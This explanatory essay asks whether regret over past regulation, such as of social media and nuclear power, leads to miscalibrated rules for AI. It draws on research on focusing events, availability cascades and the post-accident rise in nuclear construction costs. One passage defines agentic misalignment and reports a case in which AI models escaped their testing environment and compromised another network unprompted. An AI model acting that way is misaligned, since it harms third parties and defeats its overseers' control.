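# Does regret over one technology's regulation lead to badly aimed rules for the next?

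## What are regulatory regret and a miscalibrated rule?

In remarks published on 21 July, US Senator Mark Warner said that Congress had made a mistake by failing to act while social media spread, and that it must not repeat that mistake with artificial intelligence (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). Lawmakers often make promises like this after a technology has disappointed the public. Do the rules that follow fit the new technology, or are they too strict, too lax or aimed at the wrong danger?

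People already disagree about this over the AI bills now before Congress. One of them, the GUARD Act, would bar minors from companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to hold a continuing, personal conversation with a user. According to Wake Up To Politics' *Congress Never Regulated Social Media. Here Comes AI*, supporters of the bill worry that Congress will act too late, while critics think it is going from doing nothing to doing too much. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a Washington think tank, objects that many chatbot bills copy measures from social media, such as age verification, that were ineffective there. Acting too late, doing too much and choosing the wrong measure are different problems, and distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

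### Regret in both directions

Regulatory regret is the belief, formed after a harm or a loss, that governments should have regulated an earlier technology differently. Scholars also call it "policy regret". In *Economic Analysis and Policy Regret*, the environmental economist Lori Bennear (2014) identified it by its timing, with the public putting little pressure on lawmakers for reform before an extreme event and calling strongly for it afterwards. In a later book chapter, *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, Bennear (2017) added that people then believe officials should have known about the faults in the rules and corrected them in advance.

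Bennear's examples come from official inquiries in the United States. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, one inquiry found that the levee system was designed for "standard" hurricanes, not the most severe storms. Another found that inspections and regulations had been too weak to prevent a spill as large as the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission on the 2008 financial crisis blamed widespread failures of regulation and supervision.

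In all of these, the regret concerns the activity that failed, as when an oil spill leads to demands for better oil rules. Warner's promise goes further because it involves lesson transfer, which means using experience with one technology to decide how to regulate another. Research on how governments respond to disasters only partly covers lesson transfer.

People can also regret too much regulation. Many believe that regulators stifled nuclear power or kept useful genetically modified (GM) crops from farmers, and this belief is as common as its opposite in debates on those two technologies. The same events can produce both kinds of regret. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States* reported that many observers blamed the financial crisis and the Gulf oil spill on lax oversight, while others blamed the slow economic recovery partly on excessive regulation, including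 the new controls that Congress had ordered in response to the crisis.

Regret over excessive regulation can seldom be tied to a date, because the loss is often something that never happened, such as a reactor that a utility never built. Bennear's account fits this kind of regret badly because it depends on a before and an after. The definition therefore uses the wider wording "a harm or a loss".

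### Strictness, target and timing

A miscalibrated rule is one whose strictness, target or timing does not fit the risk it should reduce, given what its makers could have known. Suppose a gas heater explodes and kills a family, and a few years later electric heaters come on the market. The town council would get the strictness wrong if it required a licensed engineer to be present whenever anyone switched on an electric heater, or if, tired of the cost of its gas rules, it exempted electric heaters from all testing. It would get the target wrong if it required a gas detector on every electric heater, when the real danger is a wiring fire. It would get the timing wrong if it adopted a sound wiring standard only after builders had wired every house in town, or if it fixed the design of the plug before anyone knew which plugs were safe.

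The engineer requirement is an overcorrection, meaning a miscalibrated rule that is stricter than the risk warrants because of an earlier failure. If the council had required engineers because local engineers wanted the work, the rule would be just as bad, but it would not be an overcorrection, since regret would not have caused it. The gas detector requirement is a misdirected rule, meaning a miscalibrated rule that addresses the earlier technology's harm instead of the new technology's main harm.

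The harm from a misdirected rule is easy to underestimate because the rule itself may cost very little. A gas detector is cheap and does no damage, but the council may be satisfied that it has dealt with heaters and never address the wiring. How far the detector rule is responsible for that depends on whether the council would have passed a wiring rule without it, which we can't tell from the rule's text.

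### Why a disaster does not prove that the rule was bad

Only a ban removes a risk completely, as Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese point out in a chapter summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013). They argue that a public that wants oil has to accept some possibility of an oil spill, so disasters can happen even when regulations work perfectly. Viscusi and Zeckhauser go further in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, arguing that in many cases governments should not try to eliminate catastrophes. A ban on deepwater drilling, for example, would eliminate one source of catastrophes but would often be undesirable.

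The effect can be large. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a major accident from 2% to 0.5%. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one accident is then 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%, compared with about 45% without the rule. If many countries adopted the rule, roughly one in seven would still have a major accident within thirty years, and their regulators would probably be blamed even though the rule had greatly reduced the risk.

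The accident is still some evidence against the rule. If the rule had never worked, and the yearly risk had been 2% all along, an accident in any given year would have been four times as likely. Someone who was 90% sure of the rule beforehand should therefore drop to about 69%. That is a good reason to investigate the rule, but hardly enough to condemn it. In a 2014 talk, Bennear put the choice as "Bad Draw? New World?", noted that it can take time to tell which, and so advised against locking in reactive policies straight away.

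Sometimes, though, the regret is justified. Bennear also pointed to systematic problems in the economic analysis behind risk regulation. Real risks often have "fat tails", which means that extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve would predict. These extremes can also be correlated, so that several happen together. Analysts who leave this out will repeatedly underestimate disasters, so the public may be right to say afterward that somebody should have seen one coming.

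Telling the two situations apart requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened under a different rule that lawmakers could have chosen with the information they had. Hindsight makes this harder. People who know that a levee broke struggle to recall how unlikely the break had seemed, and they judge its designers by knowledge the designers did not have.

*Regulatory Policy*, a study of how US agencies look back at their own rules, concluded that a lack of relevant control groups was an important barrier to such reviews at the Environmental Protection Agency. A national rule covers everyone at once, so there is no unregulated group for comparison. The best substitutes are usually countries that chose differently and proposals that a legislature considered and dropped. Both are weaker than a control group, because countries differ in many other ways and a rejected proposal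 has no results to measure.

### A test for particular cases

To say that regret over one technology led to a miscalibrated rule for another is to make three claims at once, and the evidence for one does little for the others. Each case, from nuclear power to AI, therefore has to answer three questions:

1. **Was there a felt failure?** Lawmakers or the public must have believed that the earlier technology's regulation went wrong. Whether they were right does not matter at this point.
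2. **Did its lesson demonstrably enter the next technology's rules?** Good evidence would be a borrowed clause, an official justification that names the earlier case, or a record of the drafting.
3. **Did those rules fit the new risk worse than feasible alternatives?** The comparison is with rules that lawmakers could actually have passed, on what they knew then.

Speeches can easily show whether politicians feel that past regulation failed. They are much poorer evidence that a lesson from that failure shaped a rule, because politicians have other reasons to mention a past disaster. Carrigan and Coglianese observe that many lawmakers use disasters to promote pet projects that had stalled for lack of public support. A senator who already wanted age checks, for example, will naturally cite social media when arguing for them, but would have proposed the same bill anyway.

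Whether a rule fits a problem depends on how it compares with the alternatives, which go beyond stricter or looser regulation. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, listed tighter standards as one of many ways governments respond to crises. Others included disclosure, insurance, heavier penalties, reorganised agencies, research funding and economic incentives. A rule can be better than nothing and still be miscalibrated if a simple duty to disclose would have been enough, at a fraction of the cost.

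The questions also separate cases that people tend to lump together. If lawmakers regretted a failure, applied its lesson to the next technology and wrote a rule that fits, they learned from the failure. A rule that fits badly but wasn't influenced by the earlier technology is ordinary bad law.

### How strong is the link between crises and rules?

The evidence that disasters produce regulation is thinner than one would expect. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the American food and drug law of 1938, Carpenter and Sin called the idea a "commonplace assertion" among scholars, so widely held that it "remains virtually unexamined". They added that seeing regulation follow a crisis does not explain what caused the regulation.

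Ten years later, *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) brought together ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Government responses ranged from tighter standards and reorganised agencies to cosmetic measures that hid inaction. The editors' closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, repeats Carpenter and Sin's warning and gives mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as examples of crises that perhaps changed little. It also names a major reform that no crisis preceded, the Acid Rain Program of 1990. Bennear also uses Katrina to illustrate policy regret, so it seems that people can feel a great deal of regret without much regulation resulting from it.

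Balleisen (2014) noted in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* that regulatory change, when it follows a crisis, often takes a decade or more. Whether the change is significant or cosmetic depends partly on how close the crisis seems to "us" in technology and institutions, as well as geography. If this is right, lessons should pass more readily between technologies that look alike, even if their risks differ.

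*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) found that members of the US House of Representatives were, on average, less likely to support measures tied to environmental disasters than other environmental measures. This contradicts the common view that disasters increase support for stricter rules. The study covered fifteen measures tied to five disasters: the Love Canal toxic dump, the Three Mile Island reactor accident, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Eight months after Three Mile Island, for instance, the House rejected a six-month halt to new nuclear construction permits by 254 votes to 135. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to move towards stricter rules.

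Kahn's explanation for the drop in pro-green votes, in *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), is that bills written after a disaster tend to overreach, so moderates and conservatives vote against them. The drop therefore doesn't mean that disasters make Congress lenient. On that reading, the urge to overcorrect is real, but Congress stops much of it from becoming law. The study also relied on an environmental group's list of key votes, which omitted a 350 to 10 vote for more money to train nuclear inspectors. Modest responses that almost everyone supports can therefore be missing from the data.

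*The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* compared important US financial statutes and found that those passed after crises had a far greater regulatory impact than the rest. Congress often passed these laws without a legislative hearing and under procedures that restricted amendments. The paper infers from this process that such laws are likely to be less well crafted. That is plausible, but a law passed in a hurry can still suit the risk it addresses.

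None of this research measures how often regret leads to a bad rule. *Policy Shock* states that it covers cases in which regulatory change typically did follow a crisis, in order to study how the change happened, so it cannot show how often crises lead to change. This selection bias is worse in arguments about overreaction, because people who resent a rule for being too strict keep talking about it and have no reason to argue about one that fits. Balleisen's list of older regulation that followed crises includes railway safety equipment after accidents, public health systems after cholera and pollution controls after London's "killer fogs". These are seldom cited in arguments about whether lawmakers overreact.

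Showing that regret makes rules worse would require comparing the share of miscalibrated rules among those that grew out of regret with the share among those that did not. A handful of famous failures can't provide either figure. Nuclear power and GM crops are famous examples largely because many people think the rules went wrong. They can show that regret sometimes misleads lawmakers, and how, but relying on them will tend to produce overestimates of how often it does.

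### Two kinds of harm from AI

The dispute over AI is mostly about which harms rules should target. The CHATBOT Act addresses content harm, which is harm from what a system shows or says to people. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, the Act would direct companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide. Agentic misalignment occurs when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or using accounts, pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not authorise. A letter from senators that the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) published in August describes an example from the month before, when OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised another organisation's network without being instructed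 to do so. Regret over social media can prompt concern about either harm. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited the failure on social media while warning about developers losing control of their agents.

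## How does a lesson from one technology reach the rules for another?

Regret over one technology affects the rules for another only if somebody applies it to the new case. A disaster may push the subject onto the agenda, a vivid memory may make the new risk look bigger, officials may want protection from blame, and a drafter in a hurry may copy an old clause. Only some of these influences leave evidence. Readers can find a copied clause in a statute, but they mostly have to guess what a legislator was picturing when voting on it.

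### Getting onto the agenda

Legislatures always face more problems than they have time for, so a problem usually needs a push before anyone deals with it. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon called one kind of push a "focusing event". Birkland defined the term more strictly in *After Disaster*, which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under that definition, as summarised in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals possible harm. The harm falls mainly on one place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time.

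In Kingdon's account, an event opens a short window in which people who already have a policy proposal can attach it to the problem everyone is now discussing. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, for instance, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

A sudden, visible harm draws attention, but that attention may not change policy. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters fail to change the policy agenda and that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for change by itself. More often, experience of the same problem has to build up. School shootings get a lot of attention but do not often change policy, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own versions of the problem. Even a new law is poor evidence of learning, since many laws passed after disasters simply give more money to existing programmes.

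Slow harms don't fit the definition of a focusing event well. Although COVID-19 dominated Congress and the news, DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it was not strictly a focusing event, because it unfolded gradually and experts had expected something like it. The harms that people blame on social media also built up over years. There was no single day when everybody saw what had gone wrong, which leaves more room to argue about what the lesson was.

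People also need a story about what an event meant before they apply its lesson to another technology. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes how policy entrepreneurs, people who promote a particular policy, use narratives to establish what an event means and press for change. If the accepted story of a reactor accident is that experts hid the dangers of a new technology, the lesson can apply to almost any later invention, whereas a story about a stuck valve would limit it to reactors.

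### Judging a risk by what comes to mind

Once a danger is on the agenda, people often judge how big it is by the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which an event seems more likely the more easily they can think of an example. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how this shortcut can make public alarm grow. People who know little about a risk adopt the belief that others seem to hold. Some who have doubts keep quiet or go along, to win approval or avoid criticism. Every public expression of alarm makes the danger easier to recall, and so more plausible, which leads to more alarm. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and they call people who start one on purpose availability entrepreneurs.

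Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical dump. When the local press reported residents' fears in the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replied that the contamination it had found was not threatening. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised petitions and protests and eventually appeared on national television. Studies reporting miscarriages and damaged chromosomes got wide coverage, though later reviews discredited them. People who questioned the alarm were accused of joining a cover-up. In polls, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on waste sites. Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. In 1999, Kuran and Sunstein judged that nobody had yet proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone.

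A scare over one place led to Superfund, a clean-up programme for the whole country. But the EPA had been drafting such a law before the scare, so the scare did more to win votes for the law than to shape its content. Superfund was also still a law about waste dumps. Kuran and Sunstein observe that people tend to think about each risk in isolation, which helps to explain why some US rules cost $100,000 for each life saved and others well over $10 million. This suggests that a scare over one technology will spread to the next only if something convinces people that the two belong together.

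Cascades matter for later technologies mainly because their effects last. Once a law is in place, anyone who doubts the danger has little to gain from saying so, and younger people learn about the episode from a public debate that the scare shaped. A discredited lesson can therefore persist until a new technology arrives and determine which of its risks people want to guard against. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that nobody can take precautions against everything, because precautions create their own hazards, and that people who try to be cautious often guard against whichever risk is easiest to picture.

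Cascades can also do good. They can spread true beliefs as fast as false ones, and Kuran and Sunstein credit them with overcoming public apathy about real problems that people had noticed privately but did not dare to mention.

### Officials under pressure

Politicians have their own reasons to remember an earlier failure. According to Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), they care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) note that scholars generally attribute blame avoidance to officeholders' wish to avoid losses. A politician who saw colleagues attacked for ignoring social media has an obvious motive to have a record of acting on AI.

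Politicians who fear blame can respond in different ways. The strategies Weaver lists include passing the buck, finding a scapegoat, jumping on the bandwagon and keeping an issue off the agenda. Jumping on the bandwagon can produce a stricter law than the risk warrants, while keeping the issue off the agenda produces no law. Weaver later found, in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), that politics dominated by attacks on opponents tends to end in stalemate. Fear of blame is therefore a weak explanation for overcorrection unless politicians also had a reason to see doing nothing as more dangerous than doing too much.

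Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, point out that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a harmful drug, the patients who die can be named, but when it holds back a useful one, usually nobody can say who would have lived. A drug that causes five deaths and prevents ten saves five lives on balance, but an agency that fears the five visible deaths may reject it. Organised patients can change this. The FDA sped up access to AIDS drugs after vigorous lobbying.

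Viscusi and Gayer argue more broadly that officials can be irrational too, and that voters press them to act on the public's mistakes. Yet economists who document people's irrational choices often propose that government correct them. The two cite a count in which 95.5% of behavioural economics articles that proposed paternalistic policies contained no analysis of policymakers' own abilities. Expertise helps somewhat. In one survey, judges estimated the risks of various causes of death more accurately than the public did, but still tended to overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones.

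Another bias Viscusi and Gayer describe is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks whose size is uncertain. People generally prefer a car with a known defect risk of 2 in 1,000 to a newer model with an even chance of a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 3 in 1,000, even though the average risk is the same. In an experiment with judges, most recommended that a company sell a drug with a known risk rather than a new one with an uncertain but lower risk. Viscusi and Gayer see the same pattern in how governments treat GM crops and nanoparticles.

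Ambiguity aversion would make officials strict with a new technology even if no earlier technology had ever gone wrong, so an overly strict rule is not by itself evidence that regret caused it. *Behavioral Public Choice* also gives mostly examples of too much regulation, although the tendency to underestimate large risks should produce rules that are too lax as well.

### Answering an easier question

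Officials and voters may also use the old case without realising it. In his December 2002 Nobel Prize lecture, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing the switch.

In one test, psychology graduate students read a sketch that described a fictitious student, Tom W., as orderly, dull and keen on science fiction, then ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. The researchers had written the sketch to resemble students in the less popular fields, and had told participants that it was based on personality tests of doubtful validity. Participants should therefore have given it little weight and relied mostly on the size of each field. Instead, their rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with another group's rankings of how closely Tom resembled the students in each field.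 Resemblance and field size had a correlation of −0.65, so judging by resemblance led participants to favor the smaller fields.

Predicting how much harm a new technology will do, and by what means, is much harder than guessing Tom W.'s field of study. A legislator could instead ask an easier question, such as how much the technology looks like social media or how they feel about the companies that make it. Kahneman reports evidence that people use their feelings to judge the risks and benefits of technologies. Resemblance is some evidence, but only when the shared features are the ones that cause the harm. The same model can power a companion chatbot on a teenager's phone, which looks a lot like a social media app, and an AI agent running code on a company's servers, which doesn't.

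These experiments studied students, and nobody can directly observe legislators making the substitution. People correct themselves when the right rule comes to mind in time, but time pressure makes this less likely, and legislatures often write laws in a hurry after a crisis.

### Deciding what the technology "is"

People state analogies openly and can dispute them, unlike attribute substitution, which happens silently. *AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), traces comparisons through five stages of the response to a technology. The comparisons affect which inventions attract engineers and investors, which academic fields study the consequences, which problems reach the political agenda, which solutions policymakers consider, and how legislatures and courts apply the law.

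The effect is clearest when policymakers choose among solutions. People tend to ask who owns data when they call it "the new oil", but how to share it when they compare it to sunlight. Treating AI systems as products makes product safety law seem the natural tool, although LawAI notes that this approach can miss risks that arise during development. In US law, a comparison can determine who is liable. If courts treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, its maker might have some of the protection that online services have for what their users post, but it might have none if they treat the chatbot as the author of its own statements.

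The review collects 55 analogies for AI, two of which correspond closely to the two kinds of harm in the current debate. Policymakers who think of AI as a companion will look at privacy, deception and whether users trust it too much. Those who think of it as an agent will look at its incentives, whether it does what the person who delegated the task wanted, and what happens when several agents interact. Both descriptions can be accurate for the same system, so it is a mistake to write the whole law around one of them.

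*From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, cites experiments in which participants who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour rehabilitation than those who read about it as a "beast". LawAI notes that in a 2011 study of this kind, most participants given the virus metaphor still preferred law-and-order measures, though by a smaller majority. A metaphor may therefore change some people's views without changing which policy most people prefer. The review gathers many cases in which an analogy plausibly mattered, but it does not measure how often one changed a law.

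Analogies are also useful when they fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) observes that many proposals for AI adapt nuclear institutions, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. It argues that researchers also learn something important if they find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. To learn this, somebody has to check for differences between the two technologies before copying the policy.

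### Reusing old rules

Drafters of rules for a new technology usually start from existing ones. LawAI notes that extending an existing law by analogy is often easier and cheaper than writing a new one, especially for treaties, where any amendment can reopen years of negotiation. When drafters reuse an old statute, an agency's powers or a standard form, they apply duties designed for a different technology. A risk-assessment form passed from nuclear power to GM crops in this way, and US regulators at one time applied telephone rules to broadband.

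Reuse of legal wording leaves better evidence than any other route, because researchers can compare the old and new texts line by line. But it doesn't show that regret was the reason, because lawyers copy clauses that worked well and clauses that they simply have to hand.

Reuse fails when the old rule's wording no longer matches its purpose, a problem LawAI calls "governance misspecification". In the 1990s, for example, US export controls on "high-performance computers" used thresholds that did not allow nearly enough for how quickly computers improve. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could position them in space without technically putting them in orbit.

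An agency that borrows the form of an earlier rule can also borrow its bias. Viscusi and Gayer describe how the EPA estimated cancer risks at waste sites by multiplying several quantities, such as the concentration of a chemical and the amount that people take in, using a high-end value for each. If four such values each have only a 5% chance of being exceeded, they put the chance that the true risk is as large as the estimate at 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. That is the chance that all four quantities are extreme at once, but other combinations could produce an equally high risk. If the quantities are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves of equal width, the chance is closer to 1 in 2,000. Either way, combining four cautious values greatly exaggerates the risk.

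The procedure also counted people who might be exposed in the future the same way as people who actually were. One Superfund clean-up was meant to stop children from eating contaminated dirt. The judge in the case, Stephen Breyer, pointed out that the site was an unoccupied swamp, so no children were eating the dirt there.

### Why borrowing can be rational

All these routes can mislead, but it is still reasonable to consult the old case. A new technology has no record, so someone who must decide now and knows of one similar technology would be foolish to ignore it. Kuran and Sunstein themselves write that people with little information can gain from following others, and that judging by the examples that come to mind may be the best method available to someone unable to make a long search. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the example.

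Kahneman states the principle in words: unreliable evidence deserves little weight, and without valid evidence a prediction should go back to the average. A standard formula from statistics makes this exact:

**expected harm of the new technology = m + ρ · r · (a − m)**

Here *m* is the average harm across technologies and *a* is the harm people observed from the old technology. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely harm from the old technology tracks harm from the new one. The reliability *r* is the share of the variation in observed harm that comes from real differences between technologies rather than measurement error.

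The formula assumes that the harms of the two technologies are jointly normal, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and that a straight line describes the relation between them. It also assumes that both harms have the same mean and variance, and that observation errors are random and average zero. If a cascade has inflated every report of the old harm, *r* will not correct for the inflation, and someone has to lower *a* before applying the formula.

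In an invented example with harm in arbitrary units, *m* = 10, *a* = 50 and *r* = 0.8, and the correlation between social media and chatbots for content harm is 0.6. The observed figure of 50 is probably somewhat too high, because extreme observations tend to include some error in the same direction, so the best estimate of social media's true harm is 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 42. Only 0.6 of the gap between 42 and the average carries over to chatbots, so the estimate for chatbots is 10 + 0.6 × 32 = 29.2.

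Lawmakers who copy the old figure of 50 overcorrect by 20.8. Those who dismiss social media as irrelevant and stay at 10 are almost as far off, at 19.2 too low. Copying is exactly right only if both the correlation and the reliability are perfect. It can also make lawmakers too lax. If people think that an earlier technology turned out nearly harmless, with *a* = 2, the estimate for the new one is about 6.2, which is higher than the 2 that lawmakers would copy.

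Suppose the harm from unauthorised action by AI agents has zero correlation with the harm from social media. The second term is then zero, and the estimate stays at **10** however harmful social media was. Lawmakers would need direct evidence, such as tests of agents and records of incidents, because the social media case gives no information about this harm. The 10 is also a doubtful starting point, and not a reassuring one, because it is an average over earlier technologies, few of which could take actions of their own.

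The example shows why "Is AI like social media?" is a poor question. The correlation depends on the harm, so the same two technologies can have a high correlation for one harm and none for another. Nobody has measured these correlations, and people may guess them from surface resemblance, which is another case of attribute substitution. A true correlation of exactly zero is also unlikely. Social media and AI agents both come from companies that compete to release products quickly, so a lesson about companies hiding bad test results might carry over even though a lesson about harmful posts does not.

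How strict a rule should be depends on the burden it imposes and how much harm it would prevent, so even a correct estimate of harm does not settle the question. A single observation also leaves most of the uncertainty in place. With the numbers for content harm, it reduces the standard deviation of the estimate by only about 16%. Bell curves also leave out fat tails, so they can understate the chance of extreme harm, which safety rules are often meant to prevent.

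Irreversible harm is a more serious omission. Viscusi and Gayer argue that the average risk should guide one-off decisions. They also argue that policy should lean towards the uncertain option where people can learn as they go, since a patient, for example, can stop taking a new drug that doesn't work. This is a good argument when people can change course. But if the first bad outcome is permanent, they can't, and a small chance of it can justify a rule that looks too strict given the average risk.

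The formula also leaves out politics. A legislator who estimates the harm at 29.2 may have to choose between a bill written for a harm of 50 and no bill. Having no bill amounts to treating the harm as zero, which is off by 29.2, while the strict bill is off by 20.8. Unless excess strictness is much worse than excess laxity, the strict bill is the better choice, and it should not be considered miscalibrated when compared with the alternatives that could have passed.

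## Did nuclear accidents produce rules that were too strict?

The accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) shaped how governments regulate nuclear power. Each had a different cause, and some of the measures that followed each accident addressed its cause much better than others.

### What failed and what changed

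At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators thought the valve was shut because they relied on a control room light that showed only that it had received the signal to close. They also misread other instruments, concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and the public received very little radiation. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there had made the same mistake, but nobody had warned the crew at Three Mile Island.

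The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then required more simulator training, an engineer on each shift to advise the operators, instruments showing the valve's true position, and reviews of control-room design. These measures closely matched what had gone wrong. The industry also founded an organisation to share operating experience, which addressed the Davis-Besse problem. Other changes had less to do with the accident's causes. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) report in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that the NRC also required builders to document their construction practices more fully, although bad construction had not caused the accident.

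At Chernobyl, operators ran a test at low power with safety systems switched off. The reactor's design made its power rise as cooling water turned to steam, and the tips of its control rods briefly sped up the reaction as they went in. The reactor exploded, and it had no full containment building to hold the radioactive material. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of this type, and governments agreed to notify each other quickly of accidents. The NRC reviewed its rules and found they needed no immediate change, because American reactors worked differently. Italy had no reactors of the Soviet design, but it closed all its reactors within four years of the accident, after referendums in 1987 went against nuclear power.

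At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, a tsunami flooded its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the regulator, the government and the plant's owner. Japan replaced the regulator and set tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and backup power, and the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready. Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. Germany's reactor safety commission had just reported that the country's plants were better protected against flooding and power loss than Fukushima had been.

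### Why American reactors became so expensive

The argument that regulators went too far after the 1979 accident is mostly about cost. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it could be built overnight, with no interest to pay. According to a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of them worked, the data covered 349 reactors in seven countries and showed that costs rose far more in the United States than elsewhere and fell continuously in South Korea. The institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* adds that about a third of the US fleet was under construction when the accident happened, and that the cost of those plants "went through the roof".

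Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the South Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility and that nobody had audited them independently. They argued that costs in the other six countries rose from the 1970s onwards. They agreed that Three Mile Island had raised costs, partly through new rules, but pointed out that 40% of US project cancellations came before the accident.

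They also objected that overnight costs leave out interest. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $4 billion, its builder spends the money evenly and interest is 8% a year. With interest, the plant costs about $5.1 billion if it takes six years to build. If new rules stretch construction to twelve years without changing the overnight cost, it costs about $6.6 billion. Counting interest makes nuclear power look more expensive, but it also makes the accident look more important, because construction took longer after 1979.

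Still, the Three Mile Island accident cannot have started the rise in costs. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) dates the switch from falling to rising costs to the late 1960s and 1970s. Safety rules may have contributed even then, since the NRC's quality standards grew more specific during the 1970s, down to how builders should place concrete. But regret over the accident was not the reason for those rules.

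Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure the causes of rising costs directly. Across 107 American plants, they found a "learning rate" of −115%, meaning that costs multiplied by 2.15 each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants with the same standard reactor design, where builders should have benefited most from practice.

They then divided the cost of one standard design into 61 accounts and calculated each account's share of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. A government cost database from 1988 listed several causes, including new safety rules, repeated design changes in response to those rules, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale.

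To separate these causes, the study modelled the containment building from its design drawings. Safety work that directly interfered with construction, such as inspectors slowing it down, accounted for about 30% of the rise in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017. Research and development accounted for another 30% or so, and worsening performance on site for most of the rest. Surveyed workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of management problems such as missing tools and overcrowded work areas.

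The 30% figure covers only the direct cost of a structure that made up 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so it does not show that safety rules caused 30% of the rise in the cost of nuclear power. Even for that building, the figure is probably too low to cover everything done for safety. The research category includes a design with a steel shell five times as thick, which lets air cool the reactor with less help from operators. Engineers wanted this partly for safety and partly for simplicity, and the study could not separate the two. The rules may also have caused some of the poor morale.

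None of these studies tests whether the rules were too strict, because none compares the rules' cost with the accidents they prevented. They do suggest that the rules were badly timed. Productivity on nuclear sites dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, while the NRC was changing its requirements and dozens of plants were half-built. A better instrument panel costs little to add to a design, but much more if the builder has to tear out the old one. The NRC could have applied urgent changes immediately and left others for new designs, which would have kept much of the safety benefit at a lower cost.

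Even so, some builders coped. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction during the accident, took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute. Its builders worked under the same federal regulator as those whose projects took much longer, so management must explain much of the difference.

### What it cost to close reactors

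The evidence of overcorrection is stronger for the shutdowns after Fukushima. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly data and machine learning to estimate how German power plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by the extra air pollution. In a 2019 version, they estimated a cost of $12 billion and about 1,100 deaths a year, so the total depends a good deal on modelling choices.

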